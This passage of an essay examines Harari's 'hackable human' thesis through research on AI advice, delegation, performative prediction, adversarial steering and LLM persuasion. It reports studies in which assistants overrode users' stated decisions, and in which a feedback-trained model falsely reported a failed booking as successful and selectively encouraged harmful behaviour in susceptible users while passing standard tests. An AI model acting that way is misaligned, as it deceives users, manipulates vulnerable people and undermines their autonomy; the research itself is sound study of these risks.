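An oracle needs only a record good enough for people to trust it, though First argued that people have little reason to trust companies with aims of their own. An agent also needs access to the person's car, bank account or email, and a goal that she has stated clearly. "Find me a good career" isn't clear in the way an address is, so an agent that acted on it would have to settle some of her ends for her. The last move happens only if the person loses the power to withdraw her permission, or stops using that power. Better advice alone doesn't bring that about. However good a navigation app is, it remains the driver's agent if she can still cancel the trip.

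In Harari's other, harder example, a man resolves at New Year to diet and go to the gym every day. A week later, he asks Cortana, Microsoft's digital assistant, to turn on the TV and order pizza. Harari asks what Cortana should do. According to Chace, Harari expects such assistants to choose more wisely than people in almost all circumstances. If Cortana refuses because the man told it earlier to reject all requests for pizza, it is following his own instruction, but it has begun to act as a sovereign if it refuses because its model predicts that he will regret the pizza.

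In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) found that existing assistants sometimes override people in roughly this way. In one test, a simulated executive spent ten rounds of conversation discussing whether he had been right to remove an employee, then asked for a message that went against the view he had reached. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied a usable message in 4 of 45 runs, and GPT-5.5 in all 45. When five of the six models were given the request with no prior conversation, they always wrote the message. In another test, a founder decided during the conversation to keep his company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses did what he asked, while another 36 were emails announcing a pause or delay in going public.

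Much of this was mild. In 38 of the 41 cases where Claude withheld a message, it asked the user to explain or reconsider, as a good secretary might. An email that announces a different decision from the user's is worse, because the user may send it. In another experiment, which used scripted replies, 60 people asked for a letter cancelling an investment and received one that only suspended it. Forty-five sent it, including 11 who still said they meant to cancel. These assistants had only a short conversation to go on, so a machine can take over a decision without knowing the person well. Newer models may behave differently.

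### What people hand over

Experiments in the 2010s gave mixed results on whether people would accept an algorithm's advice. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became reluctant to use it, even when it had done better than a human. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people accept algorithms' advice on objective matters but resist it on moral ones. Others worried that people would rely on AI too much, and Yang cites an experiment in which prompting people to examine an AI system's advice made them less likely to do so.

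Asking AI for advice has since become ordinary. In *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, Gault (2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 68 percent had asked AI for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. Many young people therefore use AI as an oracle, but the 68 percent could include both someone who once asked which phone to buy and someone who asks every night whether to leave her boyfriend. The figure also doesn't show how many followed the advice.

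In the Anthropic study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead users to false beliefs, and for ones in which users handed Claude moral judgments or decisions that should express their own values. Severe cases of each were rare, occurring in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

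The overall rate is low partly because software made up around 40 percent of use, and less than 1 percent of those conversations were moderate or severe cases. For relationships and lifestyle, the figure was about 8 percent. Some users had Claude write every message to a romantic interest, with instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Others asked whether to shower or eat first. Harari's oracle only gives advice, and many of these users relied on Claude for much more than that, although they still sent the messages themselves.

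Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe problems rose, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because of new models, a change in who left ratings, or users becoming more willing to confide. Users gave the conversations with these problems a thumbs-up more often than average. But ratings were well below average when the conversation showed, often through a statement of regret, that a user had acted on the advice against her own values. People seem to like having decisions made for them until one goes wrong, so a company that trains its assistant on immediate ratings could unintentionally encourage users to delegate decisions.

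### What usage data can show

These figures mostly measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues count a person as disempowered if her beliefs are inaccurate, or if her value judgments or actions don't fit her own values, which are seldom clear from a transcript. Suppose two women each ask Claude whether to accept a marriage proposal, and each does what it recommends. Their transcripts could be identical even if one has thought about it for months and wants a last opinion, while the other has barely thought about it.

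Only 0.018 percent of conversations contained clear signs that someone had acted against their own values, such as a user sending a message Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". The researchers consider this a lower bound, since many people who regret a message won't return to tell the chatbot, and some never realise that anything went wrong.

The study also looked at each conversation separately, so its rates don't show how serious delegation is distributed among users. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves serious delegation, and every user has 300 conversations a year. If the serious ones are spread at random, about 26 percent of users will have at least one. If they all belong to 1 percent of users, each of those users will have 30. The first pattern would probably do little harm to anyone, but the second would mean that a small group had largely stopped deciding for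 themselves.

Severe cases are so rare that small classification errors also matter. The most common severe problem, encouraging false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. If the classifier mislabelled one harmless conversation in 3,000 as severe, about 500 of those 1,140 would be errors. Anthropic's check can't rule this out, because it found only that over 95 percent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

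To find out whether delegation reduces people's autonomy, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, compare them with similar people who used AI less, and test how well they decide without it. Even such a study might not settle the philosophical dispute. Sharma and colleagues don't count losing a skill as disempowering in itself, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Mill would probably agree about navigation, but he valued the ability to choose for its own sake.

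### Choice engines

Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge* with the economist Richard Thaler, has proposed a form of delegation meant to satisfy liberals. His "choice engines" would use data about each person to advise her or set her defaults (what happens if she does nothing). They would steer her toward what she would choose if she had enough information and no behavioural biases, and she could always opt out. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critical essay on his paper "Liberal AI", describes an engine that has data showing someone eats sensibly all day but loses self-control at 10 p.m. It would leave her alone at lunch and rearrange the menu at night, without removing anything.

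Defaults chosen for each person could do a lot of good. Suppose 60 of 100 employees would be better off with pension plan A and 40 with plan B. Twenty employees study the plans and choose correctly, while the other 80 keep the default. If everyone's default is plan A, and it suits 60 percent of those 80, 68 employees end up in the right plan. If an engine instead picks the right default for each person 90 percent of the time, the total rises to 92.

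All of that gain comes from employees who never looked at the choice. An opt-out doesn't help them unless they use it. If the pension company instead put each of them in the wrong plan because that plan charged higher fees, only 20 employees would end up in the right one, although all 100 would still be free to switch.

Sunstein recognises the danger of self-interested designers and calls for regulation. The Cosmos Institute objects that even an honest engine leaves people less self-directed. Accepting one recommendation for a car does no harm, but someone who accepts a recommendation for every significant choice over ten years gets no practice in weighing options. She can still opt out, but she is poorly equipped to choose for herself. The objection applies Mill's argument about practice to a system that forbids nothing.

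The essay adds that delegating reinforces itself, because the less she practises choosing, the worse she becomes at it compared with the engine. Suppose she chooses well 60 percent of the time and the engine 70 percent, and that choosing for herself is worth an extra 0.15 to her, on a scale where getting the best option is worth 1. Choosing gives her 0.75 and delegating 0.70, so she should choose. If she delegates for some years anyway, because it's convenient, her own rate might fall to 50 percent. Choosing would then give her only 0.65, so she would do better to keep delegating. Since the engine hasn't improved, she has good reason to rely on it now only because she relied on it before.

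The evidence that relying on machines weakens people's judgment about their own lives is still thin. Cosmos Institute cites a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised mathematics with ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on the practice work but 17 percent lower on exams taken without it. In mathematics, though, someone else has settled what counts as a good answer. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss, so the design of the tool matters as well as the amount of use.

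Sunstein would probably answer with an argument from his 2015 book *Choosing Not to Choose*. People have limited time and attention, and someone who accepts a default phone plan because she would rather think about her children may be using her freedom sensibly. Forcing her to choose would also be paternalistic. He accepts that active choosing is better when people need to learn, so he could let engines set defaults for insurance but only ask questions about careers. This is a good answer for people who delegate some decisions to concentrate on others, but it doesn't help someone who ends up delegating nearly all of them, an outcome nobody planned, through steps that each looked reasonable.

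He has a harder time with the essay's other complaint, about who decides what counts as a bias. An engine that treats a late-night pizza as a failure of self-control builds in a value judgment, because the eater might regard it as the best part of her day. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein say that the aim is to make people better off as they themselves judge it. But the engine's recommendations may gradually shape that judgment until the two agree, and then asking her whether she is satisfied would no longer be an independent test. Comparing her choices with what she wanted before she used the engine would be a better test, although people also change their minds for good reasons.

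### Widening a person's own deliberation

AI can also give people more to think about and leave the decision to them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tried this with 192 Americans aged 18 to 28, each of whom named two options for an important decision, such as law school or medical school. Most then talked for at least seven minutes with one or more "future selves", animated portraits that looked 30 years older and spoke in a copy of the participant's voice. Each future self had a life story, generated by a language model, in which one option had worked out well. Participants talked with a future self for one of their options, for both, or for both plus a third option that the model generated from their goals and values. A control group thought the decision over as they normally would.

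Of the people who met both future selves, 34 percent changed their preferred option, compared with 11 percent of the control group. Of the 40 people offered a third option, 8 chose it, while only 1 of the 37 in the control group switched to an option outside the original two. Meeting a single future self also seemed to move people toward its option (18 versus 8 percent for the first option, and 15 versus 5 percent for the second), but those differences could be due to chance.

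The third option is the most promising result, because people can't choose a life they haven't thought of. But the control group received no new option. A fairer comparison would have given them the same idea in a plain sentence, to test whether the talking portrait added anything. A change of mind also doesn't show that participants thought better, especially when they had heard only success stories. The future selves did no more than ordinary reflection to increase people's sense of agency or reduce their conflict about the decision, and the study didn't track what participants went on to do.

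Even so, the design avoids one problem with choice engines. It doesn't rank the options, so the participant has to decide what matters to her. It could still influence her through what it leaves out. A tool meant to widen deliberation should probably include a future self who regretted medical school.

### Relying on a doctor

Few people think a patient with a bad knee gives up her autonomy by following her doctor's advice. She goes to him for a purpose of her own, and she has good evidence that he knows more about knees than she does. He can judge how likely an operation is to succeed, while she decides whether skiing again is worth six months of pain. If she relies on him for the first question and answers the second herself, she governs her life better than if she tried to work out both alone.

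Sharma and colleagues use the same comparison to show the risk. A doctor controls the patient's access to drugs and much of what she understands about her health, so he could easily lead her away from what she wants. To guard against this, the medical profession trains doctors in ethics and makes patient autonomy a central principle. Chatbots have no equivalent profession behind them. The patient also makes the rest of her decisions away from the doctor, whereas a chatbot user can ask about her knee, her job and her marriage in one evening.

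Relying on a machine can be just as much a person's own decision as not relying on it, if she knows what she is relying on it for and has evidence that it does that well. Her impression that it helps isn't enough. Becker and colleagues found in 2025 that experienced programmers thought AI assistants had made them faster when they had taken 19 percent longer. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people can presumably still misjudge how much a tool helps them, particularly with decisions whose results take years to appear.

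A person may even delegate a decision that shapes her whole life. Liberals generally accept an arranged marriage if the bride freely asked her parents to find someone and can turn him down, and it would be hard to object to a machine taking the parents' role merely because it's a machine. There would be more reason for concern if she had asked the machine because, after years of following its advice, she no longer trusted herself to judge a husband.

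## From predicting a choice to changing it

A woman who asks a machine to find her a husband may have little to fear if it serves only her interests. Harari's fifth premise concerns machines whose owners want something from her. He says that whoever can predict what a person will do can usually also manipulate her. But a meteorologist can predict rain without being able to stop it. Predicting a choice doesn't tell someone how his actions would change it or give him a way to take those actions, and he needs both to influence it.

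Harari's story about Coca-Cola assumes that the company knows which advertisement would change his choice and can show it to him. But the company could know that he is gay without knowing whether an advertisement with a shirtless man would work on him, since he might have bought Coke anyway or might dislike the taste. And the knowledge would be useless if the company couldn't show different advertisements to different viewers.

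### A thousand shoppers

Suppose a shop's model correctly predicts what 950 of 1,000 visitors to its website will do when they look at a coat. Without any advertising, 300 would buy it and 700 wouldn't. An advertisement would turn 20 of the 700 into buyers and change nobody else's decision. The model is 95 percent accurate, but its accuracy doesn't show which 20. It estimates what each visitor will do if the shop carries on as usual, whereas the shop needs to know this:

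effect on her = her choice with the advertisement − her choice without it

The advertisement causes 20 of the 1,000 visitors to buy the coat and doesn't change whether the other 980 buy it. A shop that showed the advertisement only to the 100 people most likely to buy might gain no sales, because those people would have bought the coat anyway.

The forecast does help a little. If all 20 are among the 700 visitors the model predicts won't buy, the shop can leave out the other 300, which raises the share of advertisements that work from 2 percent to nearly 3. Targeting people whose chance of buying is close to 50 percent may not help, because they can be undecided for different reasons. The advertisement might persuade a visitor who isn't sure the coat would suit her, but probably not one who doesn't know whether her employer will pay her this week.

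Nobody can observe the same visitor both with and without the advertisement, so the shop needs an experiment. It could show the advertisement to a random half of its visitors and compare the halves, expecting about 32 percent to buy with the advertisement and 30 percent without it. With 500 people in each half, chance would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, the shop would need more than 8,000 people in each group, and it would still learn only the average effect. With even more visitors, it could look for groups that respond unusually well. If it found that 15 of the 20 were among 100 first-time visitors, that would be more useful to the advertiser than the forecasting model.

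Large platforms are well placed to run such experiments because they have millions of users and can change what each one sees. Harari's equation for hacking humans, B × C × D (biological knowledge, computing power and data), leaves out this ability to intervene. A hospital could have as much of all three as it wanted and still have no way to get a patient to stop smoking.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

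*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that predicts a loan applicant will probably default and therefore charges her more interest. The higher payments make her more likely to default, so the prediction helps to make itself true. The paper calls such predictions performative, because using them changes the outcome. A traffic forecast can instead make itself false, since drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it. In both cases the forecast affects the outcome only because someone acts on it.

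The bank may not be able to tell from its own records how much harm the higher interest does. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats using a model as an intervention in people's lives, and a later survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), explains when records are enough to measure its effect. Suppose the interest rate rises smoothly with an applicant's predicted risk. Customers with high rates will default more often, but the bank can't separate the effect of the rate from the risk that led the bank to charge it. If the bank has only two rates, it can compare customers just above the cutoff with nearly identical customers just below it. It could also vary some rates at random. Either way, it must have recorded its predictions.

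Machine learning normally judges a model by its average error on a fixed pattern of behaviour. Perdomo and colleagues judge it by its average error on the behaviour that follows its use, which they call performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

Here θ is the model's settings, Z is a person's characteristics and behaviour, ℓ is the size of the model's error about her, and E is the average. D(θ) is the pattern of behaviour that results from using a model with those settings. In the ordinary approach, D does not depend on θ.

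A company can therefore reduce its error in two ways. It can learn, by fitting its model more closely to what people already do, or it can steer, by changing what they do so that it becomes easier to predict. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separate the two like this:

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

R(φ, θ) is the error of the new model, θ, in predicting people's behaviour while the old model, φ, is still in use. Learning reduces this error. The bracketed term is the change in error from putting the new model to use, and steering lowers error through this term.

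An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows how the two can conflict. A video site gives every science-fiction fan the same score, s, which is its prediction of the chance that she will watch a new film. The higher the score, the more it promotes the film to her. Her real chance of watching it is

0.7 + 0.2(s − 0.5)

so 70 percent of fans watch if the site starts with a neutral score of 50 percent. The table compares three other scores, using the average squared error.

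| Score | Error on the old data | Fans who watch once the score is in use | Error once the score is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.210 | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 0.213 | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 0.227 | 77% | 0.183 |

A site that only learns will first set the score at 70 percent, which fits the old data best. The extra promotion raises viewing to 74 percent, so the site updates its model. After a few rounds the score settles at 75 percent, where exactly 75 percent of fans watch and new data give the site no reason to change it. A score of 83 percent produces less error, even though only 77 percent of fans then watch, because it makes fans behave more alike, and this reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. That score fits the old data worst of the three, so the site would discover its advantage only by trying it or by modelling how viewers respond to promotion.

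So even a company that wanted only accurate forecasts could have a reason to steer people. Accuracy can also make a model seem more informative than it is. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that predictions that influence outcomes can match the real frequencies perfectly and still explain none of the variation in what happens. Suppose an app forecasts jams on two bridges. If it predicted that one would be clearer, drivers would crowd onto that bridge and jam it. The only forecast that stays accurate is 50 percent for both, which doesn't help a driver choose between them.

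*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes the need for accuracy from the wish to bring about a particular outcome. It notes that doctors predict an illness partly to prevent it. A medical forecast may therefore be most useful when it turns out to be wrong.

### Measuring the power to steer

Research on performative prediction, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it, looks for models that work well on the behaviour they themselves bring about. Hardt and her co-authors' measure of performative power addresses a different question, which is how far a company could move its users at all:

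P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of users, |U| is the number of users, and F is the set of changes the company could make, such as a new ranking. For each user u, z(u) is what she does now and z_f(u) is what she would do after change f. For each change, the formula averages the distance between z(u) and z_f(u) over all users, and "sup" picks out the largest of these averages (strictly, the smallest number that none of them exceeds).

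If each changed decision counts as a distance of 1, the advertisement shows that the shop's performative power is at least 20/1,000, or 0.02. The true figure could be higher, because other actions, such as halving the price, might change more decisions. Suppose the advertisement had also put off 10 people who would otherwise have bought the coat. The average distance would then be 0.03, because changes in opposite directions don't cancel out. But an experiment that compared total sales would show only 10 extra buyers, or 0.01. Such experiments can therefore establish a minimum for a company's power, but they may underestimate it.

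Hardt and colleagues prove that steering people can improve a company's accuracy over learning alone by at most a constant multiplied by P. If P is zero, the company gains no accuracy by steering, however good its model. In their simple economic model, a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each user has the most power. Competition reduces that power, and even two companies bring it to zero if their services are identical. That result depends on users switching freely, which is a strong assumption when leaving a site can mean moving ten years of photographs.

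Performative power measures how much behaviour changes but not in which direction, so it is a limited guide to control. A search engine that shuffled its results at random would change many clicks without steering anyone toward a target. A company needs performative power to steer its users, but it may have a lot and still not know how to get them to do what it wants.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured performative power over real searches. The researchers recruited 85 people to install a browser extension and recorded 56,971 clicks over five months, nearly all on Google. Each time someone searched, the extension randomly either left the results page unchanged or altered it, for example by swapping the first two results. The change took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay for users to notice.

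Moving the top result down one place reduced its share of clicks from 43 to 24 percent. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points, more than half its clicks. So for these users, Google's performative power over clicks on the top result was at least 0.27. The European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop when it investigated Google for favouring its own shopping service. The top result lost still more clicks when the page also had shopping boxes and advertisements. Searches that normally showed the boxes produced only 3.2 percent of clicks. On these searches, the top result lost 66 percent of its clicks when it moved down a place on a page with boxes and advertisements, compared with a page that had neither.

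Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the 66 percent figure to estimate how much of a rival shopping site's search traffic Google could influence. They suppose that 80 percent of the traffic comes from Google, that 70 percent of this arrives while the site is among the top two results, and that the average effect on those two positions is a fifth smaller than 66 percent. Then

0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 0.30

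so Google could influence about 30 percent of the traffic. The shares are assumptions, but the calculation shows why a company needs both a strong effect on each user and a large share of the users.

The browser extension had no information about the people whose clicks it changed. It made the same kinds of swap for everyone, and position influenced their choices much as it did for Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who favoured whichever stockings lay on the right. A technique that works on most people can therefore give a company considerable influence without a model of each person. But Google's usual first result got more clicks at the top of the page than other results did when the extension put them there, so people still paid some attention to what the results were. The researchers had also approached the participants personally, and choosing a link is a much smaller decision than choosing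 how to vote or whom to marry.

### An adversary trained on human choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) come closest to testing Harari's fifth premise directly. They first trained a small neural network to predict people's choices in a simple task. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to push that network toward a target. The adversary learned by trial and error, which would have taken far too many rounds with human volunteers. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

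In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between a square on the left and a square on the right. After each choice they saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary decided before each choice which squares would pay, and its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply reward one side. The 157 participants chose the target 70 percent of the time, whereas equal rewards might suggest 50 percent. The adversary tended to put rewards on the target when participants were likely to choose it, and on the other square when they were unlikely to choose that one, so they seldom saw the other square's rewards.

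The second task tested self-control. Participants had to press a key when they saw one symbol and hold back when they saw a rarer one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only when the rarer symbol appeared, and it received no information about the individual participant. The 139 people who faced it made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the symbols in random order.

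The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round a participant received 20 units of money and could hand over some of it. The adversary received three times that amount and chose how much to return. Against 209 people, an adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. A second adversary, trained to equalise earnings, narrowed the gap between itself and 155 other participants, so the same method can also serve a benign goal.

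A better model of people gave the adversary more control in these experiments. In the squares task, an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the researchers' model of human choice to pick the target only 58 percent of the time, while the adversary trained on human data reached 76 percent against the same model. But this was a model of how people in general respond to rewards, updated with each participant's latest choices. *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 follow-up to this kind of work by George, Iyer and colleagues, studies how an adversary's rewards steer people and proposes a way to detect such steering. Its networks have just four internal units, which track a person's recent choices and are far from representing her deepest fears and hopes.

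The experiments probably carry over best to small, repeated choices in an app that controls the rewards. A game can control when a player wins, and a shopping app can time its discounts. Both can collect large amounts of data on how people respond and detect within seconds whether a change worked.

These results carry over much less well to the decisions Harari cares about most. Participants had no reason to prefer either square, and the adversary controlled almost everything they could learn about which one gave rewards. It misled them about where to find rewards but didn't change their desire for rewards. Someone choosing a career has wishes of her own, hears from friends and employers, and faces the decision only a few times in her life. Dezfouli and colleagues also warn that their model may predict people badly once an adversary pushes them into situations its training data didn't cover.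 Even in the squares task, people chose the square the adversary was steering them away from 30 percent of the time.

### Shifting preferences by accident

Dezfouli's team gave their adversaries a target, but a recommender can change what people want even when nobody has set that as its goal. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains that this can happen when a company trains a system to maximise long-term engagement. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because the site has more videos that suit them, so a system gets more engagement if its users develop those tastes.

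Suppose a woman watches 6 minutes a day if a site shows her chess videos and 5 if it shows her cookery. A system that maximizes each day's viewing separately will show her chess, for a total of 180 minutes over 30 days. But if ten days of cookery videos increase her interest enough that she then watches 8 minutes a day, showing her cookery all month brings in 10 × 5 + 20 × 8 = 210 minutes. A system trained to maximize monthly viewing will therefore show her cookery. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants her to care less about chess and the system contains no explicit record of her tastes.

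In simulations, Carroll and colleagues found that a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences toward a single point. One that optimised only for immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree, so optimising for the short term doesn't remove the problem. To measure the shift, they compared how much users valued what they chose with how much they would have valued it if their preferences had developed "naturally". For the cookery viewer, assuming her interest would otherwise have stayed at 5 minutes, the difference is 3 minutes a day for 20 days, or 60 of her 210 minutes. By this measure, the long-term system did 35 percent worse than the short-term one, which did 40 percent worse than a system penalised for shifting preferences.

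Carroll and colleagues estimated how preferences would develop naturally by simulating a recommender that picks items at random. This is a questionable standard, because a random feed also influences people, and someone who discovers a love of opera through a good recommendation hasn't obviously been harmed. The users were simulated too, and the researchers wrote in 2022 that the extent of harmful preference change on real platforms "has yet to be measured". Clicks alone aren't enough to measure this change, because a woman may click on more cookery videos when the site promotes them even if her tastes haven't changed. Researchers would have to assign people to different recommenders for months and then find out what those people chose elsewhere.

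Chatbots can adapt to individual users more flexibly than a recommender can, because they generate a new reply for each one. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use.

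The researchers then had only some of the therapy users approve of such encouragement. Background information hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

A simple calculation shows why training would favour giving harmful encouragement only to susceptible users. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible. Among ordinary users, 80 percent approve of good advice and 10 percent approve of harmful encouragement. Among susceptible users, 10 percent approve of good advice and 90 percent approve of harmful encouragement. Giving everyone good advice gets 786 approvals, and giving everyone harmful encouragement gets 116. Giving harmful encouragement to the 20 susceptible users and good advice to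 the rest gets 802. The 16 extra approvals are enough to reward the model for telling the two groups apart. An average measure such as performative power would barely change, since the targeting could affect no more than 2 percent of users.

As a safeguard, Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training. The model did better on safety tests, but its harmful behaviour fell only slightly. They also used another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data, which worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than they had before training.

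The experiment can't show how often this happens to real people, because the researchers wrote both the users' susceptibility and the hints about it into the simulation. It shows that training can find and exploit such a pattern if one exists, though the language model Williams and colleagues used is small and old by current standards. Anthropic's study of real conversations with Claude gives some reason to think the pattern might exist, since users were more likely than average to approve of conversations that showed signs of them holding false beliefs or handing over decisions. But that study didn't test whether training on those ratings would produce manipulation.

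In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) accepts that personalised models could manipulate people but thinks developers can manage the danger by letting a model adapt to each user within safety limits that apply to everyone. She has a good case that a model trained on average preferences serves unusual people badly, and fixed limits could stop a personalised model from recommending drugs to anybody. The limits would be less effective against a reply that is harmless for most people but harmful for a particular user, such as telling someone who already depends too heavily on a chatbot that she can always rely on it.

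Gârbacea also wants models to keep learning from users' ratings and engagement as their preferences change, and says the main difficulty is telling lasting preferences from passing noise. But a preference can also last because the model helped create it. To check for this, a developer could keep a random group of users on a version that doesn't adapt to them, and compare how their preferences develop with how other users' preferences do.

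## What personal data add to persuasion

The hackable human thesis predicts that influence grows with knowledge of the individual, so a message tailored to someone's personal data should persuade them more than a generic message from the same sender. To test this, researchers need to randomly assign people to groups and vary only the personal data the persuader has. A trial that compares a chatbot given personal data with a leaflet, or with no message, can show that the chatbot persuades people, but not that the data helped.

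### Personality and advertisements

Psychological targeting means fitting a message to the recipient's personality. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, tested it with real Facebook advertisements. Advertisers couldn't select users by personality, so the researchers selected them by Likes that tend to go with a trait, such as "Stargate" for introversion. Their largest campaign reached 3.1 million women with advertisements for a beauty retailer. Some advertisements were meant to appeal to extraverts and others to introverts, and each kind went to both audiences. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw a mismatched one, though they were no more likely to click.

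Matched advertisements produced about 15 purchases per 100,000 women, compared with 10 for mismatched ones. But a company without personal data would send everyone its best advertisement. By the campaign's figures, showing all the women the advertisements for introverts would have produced about 13.6 purchases per 100,000. Matching improved on that by about 11 percent, compared with 54 percent over mismatched advertisements.

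The other two campaigns were smaller. Among 84,176 users who saw advertisements for a crossword app, matching raised installations by a factor of 1.31, but the benefit was clear only for people low in openness to experience. The last promoted a puzzle game to 534,250 users whom the company already considered likely customers and who tended to be introverted. An advertisement written for introverts raised the installation rate to 0.37 percent, from 0.32 percent with the company's standard advertisement.

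Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had not randomly assigned users to the advertisements. *The A-B Test Deception* explains the general problem, which is that a platform's algorithm delivers each advertisement to its own optimised mix of users. Suppose regular online shoppers buy at a rate of 20 per 100,000 and other women at a rate of 10, whichever advertisement they see. If regular shoppers make up three-quarters of the women who get the matched advertisement and a quarter of those who get the mismatched one, the rates will be 17.5 and 12.5. Matching will seem to raise sales by 40 percent even though it had no effect. Matz and her co-authors replied that Facebook's algorithms were highly unlikely to explain their results. They may be right, since the imbalance would have had to favour matched advertisements among both introverts and extraverts,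 but the campaign results can't rule out that explanation.

Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that acquired data on millions of Facebook users without their permission, made this kind of targeting notorious, but the scandal did not show how many votes the firm changed. Matz and colleagues mention press reports that a 2016 US presidential campaign used psychological profiles to keep people from voting, but say it is uncertain whether the reports are true.

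Later experimenters controlled who saw which message, but often measured only what people thought of it. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which reports four studies with 440 to 804 British participants each, every person rated how persuasive ten political advertisements were. People gave higher ratings to advertisements that suited their personality, and in a 2025 follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, warnings didn't remove the difference. But people can call an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds. The original study cites a correlation of only 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) also asked what people would pay. Participants who were one standard deviation more extraverted offered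 $33 more for an iPhone after reading an advertisement ChatGPT wrote for extraverts.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of real donations. In both, appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones. Correctly personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of the two. When matched appeals are compared with mismatched ones, part of the apparent benefit of matching may therefore be the harm done by the mismatch. A sender can avoid that harm without knowing anything about the recipient, by sending a generic appeal.

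### Trials with language models

A language model can write a different message for every voter at almost no cost. In a 2024 trial with 8,587 people and four political issues, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether such tailoring makes messages more persuasive (*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*). GPT-4 wrote messages either with or without the recipient's demographic and political data. The messages were broadly persuasive, but the tailored ones were not significantly more so. *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) suggests that tailoring a text may not be very effective, or that GPT-4 may have been bad at it. Hackenburg added that a model might make better use of personal data in a longer conversation.

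In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 people to ten-minute debates against GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants who debated GPT-4 when it had this information had 81.2 percent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward than those who debated a human who lacked it.

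That number is often taken for the effect of personal data. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, cites it as the gain over a persuader without such data. But the comparison changes two things at once, replacing a person with a machine and giving the machine information. The published estimates allow the two to be separated:

1.812 = 1.219 × 1.487

Replacing the human opponent with GPT-4 multiplied the odds of agreement by 1.219, and giving GPT-4 the six facts multiplied them by a further 1.487. If 30 of 100 people would have ended up agreeing with a human opponent, about 34 would have agreed with GPT-4 when it lacked those facts and 44 when it had them.

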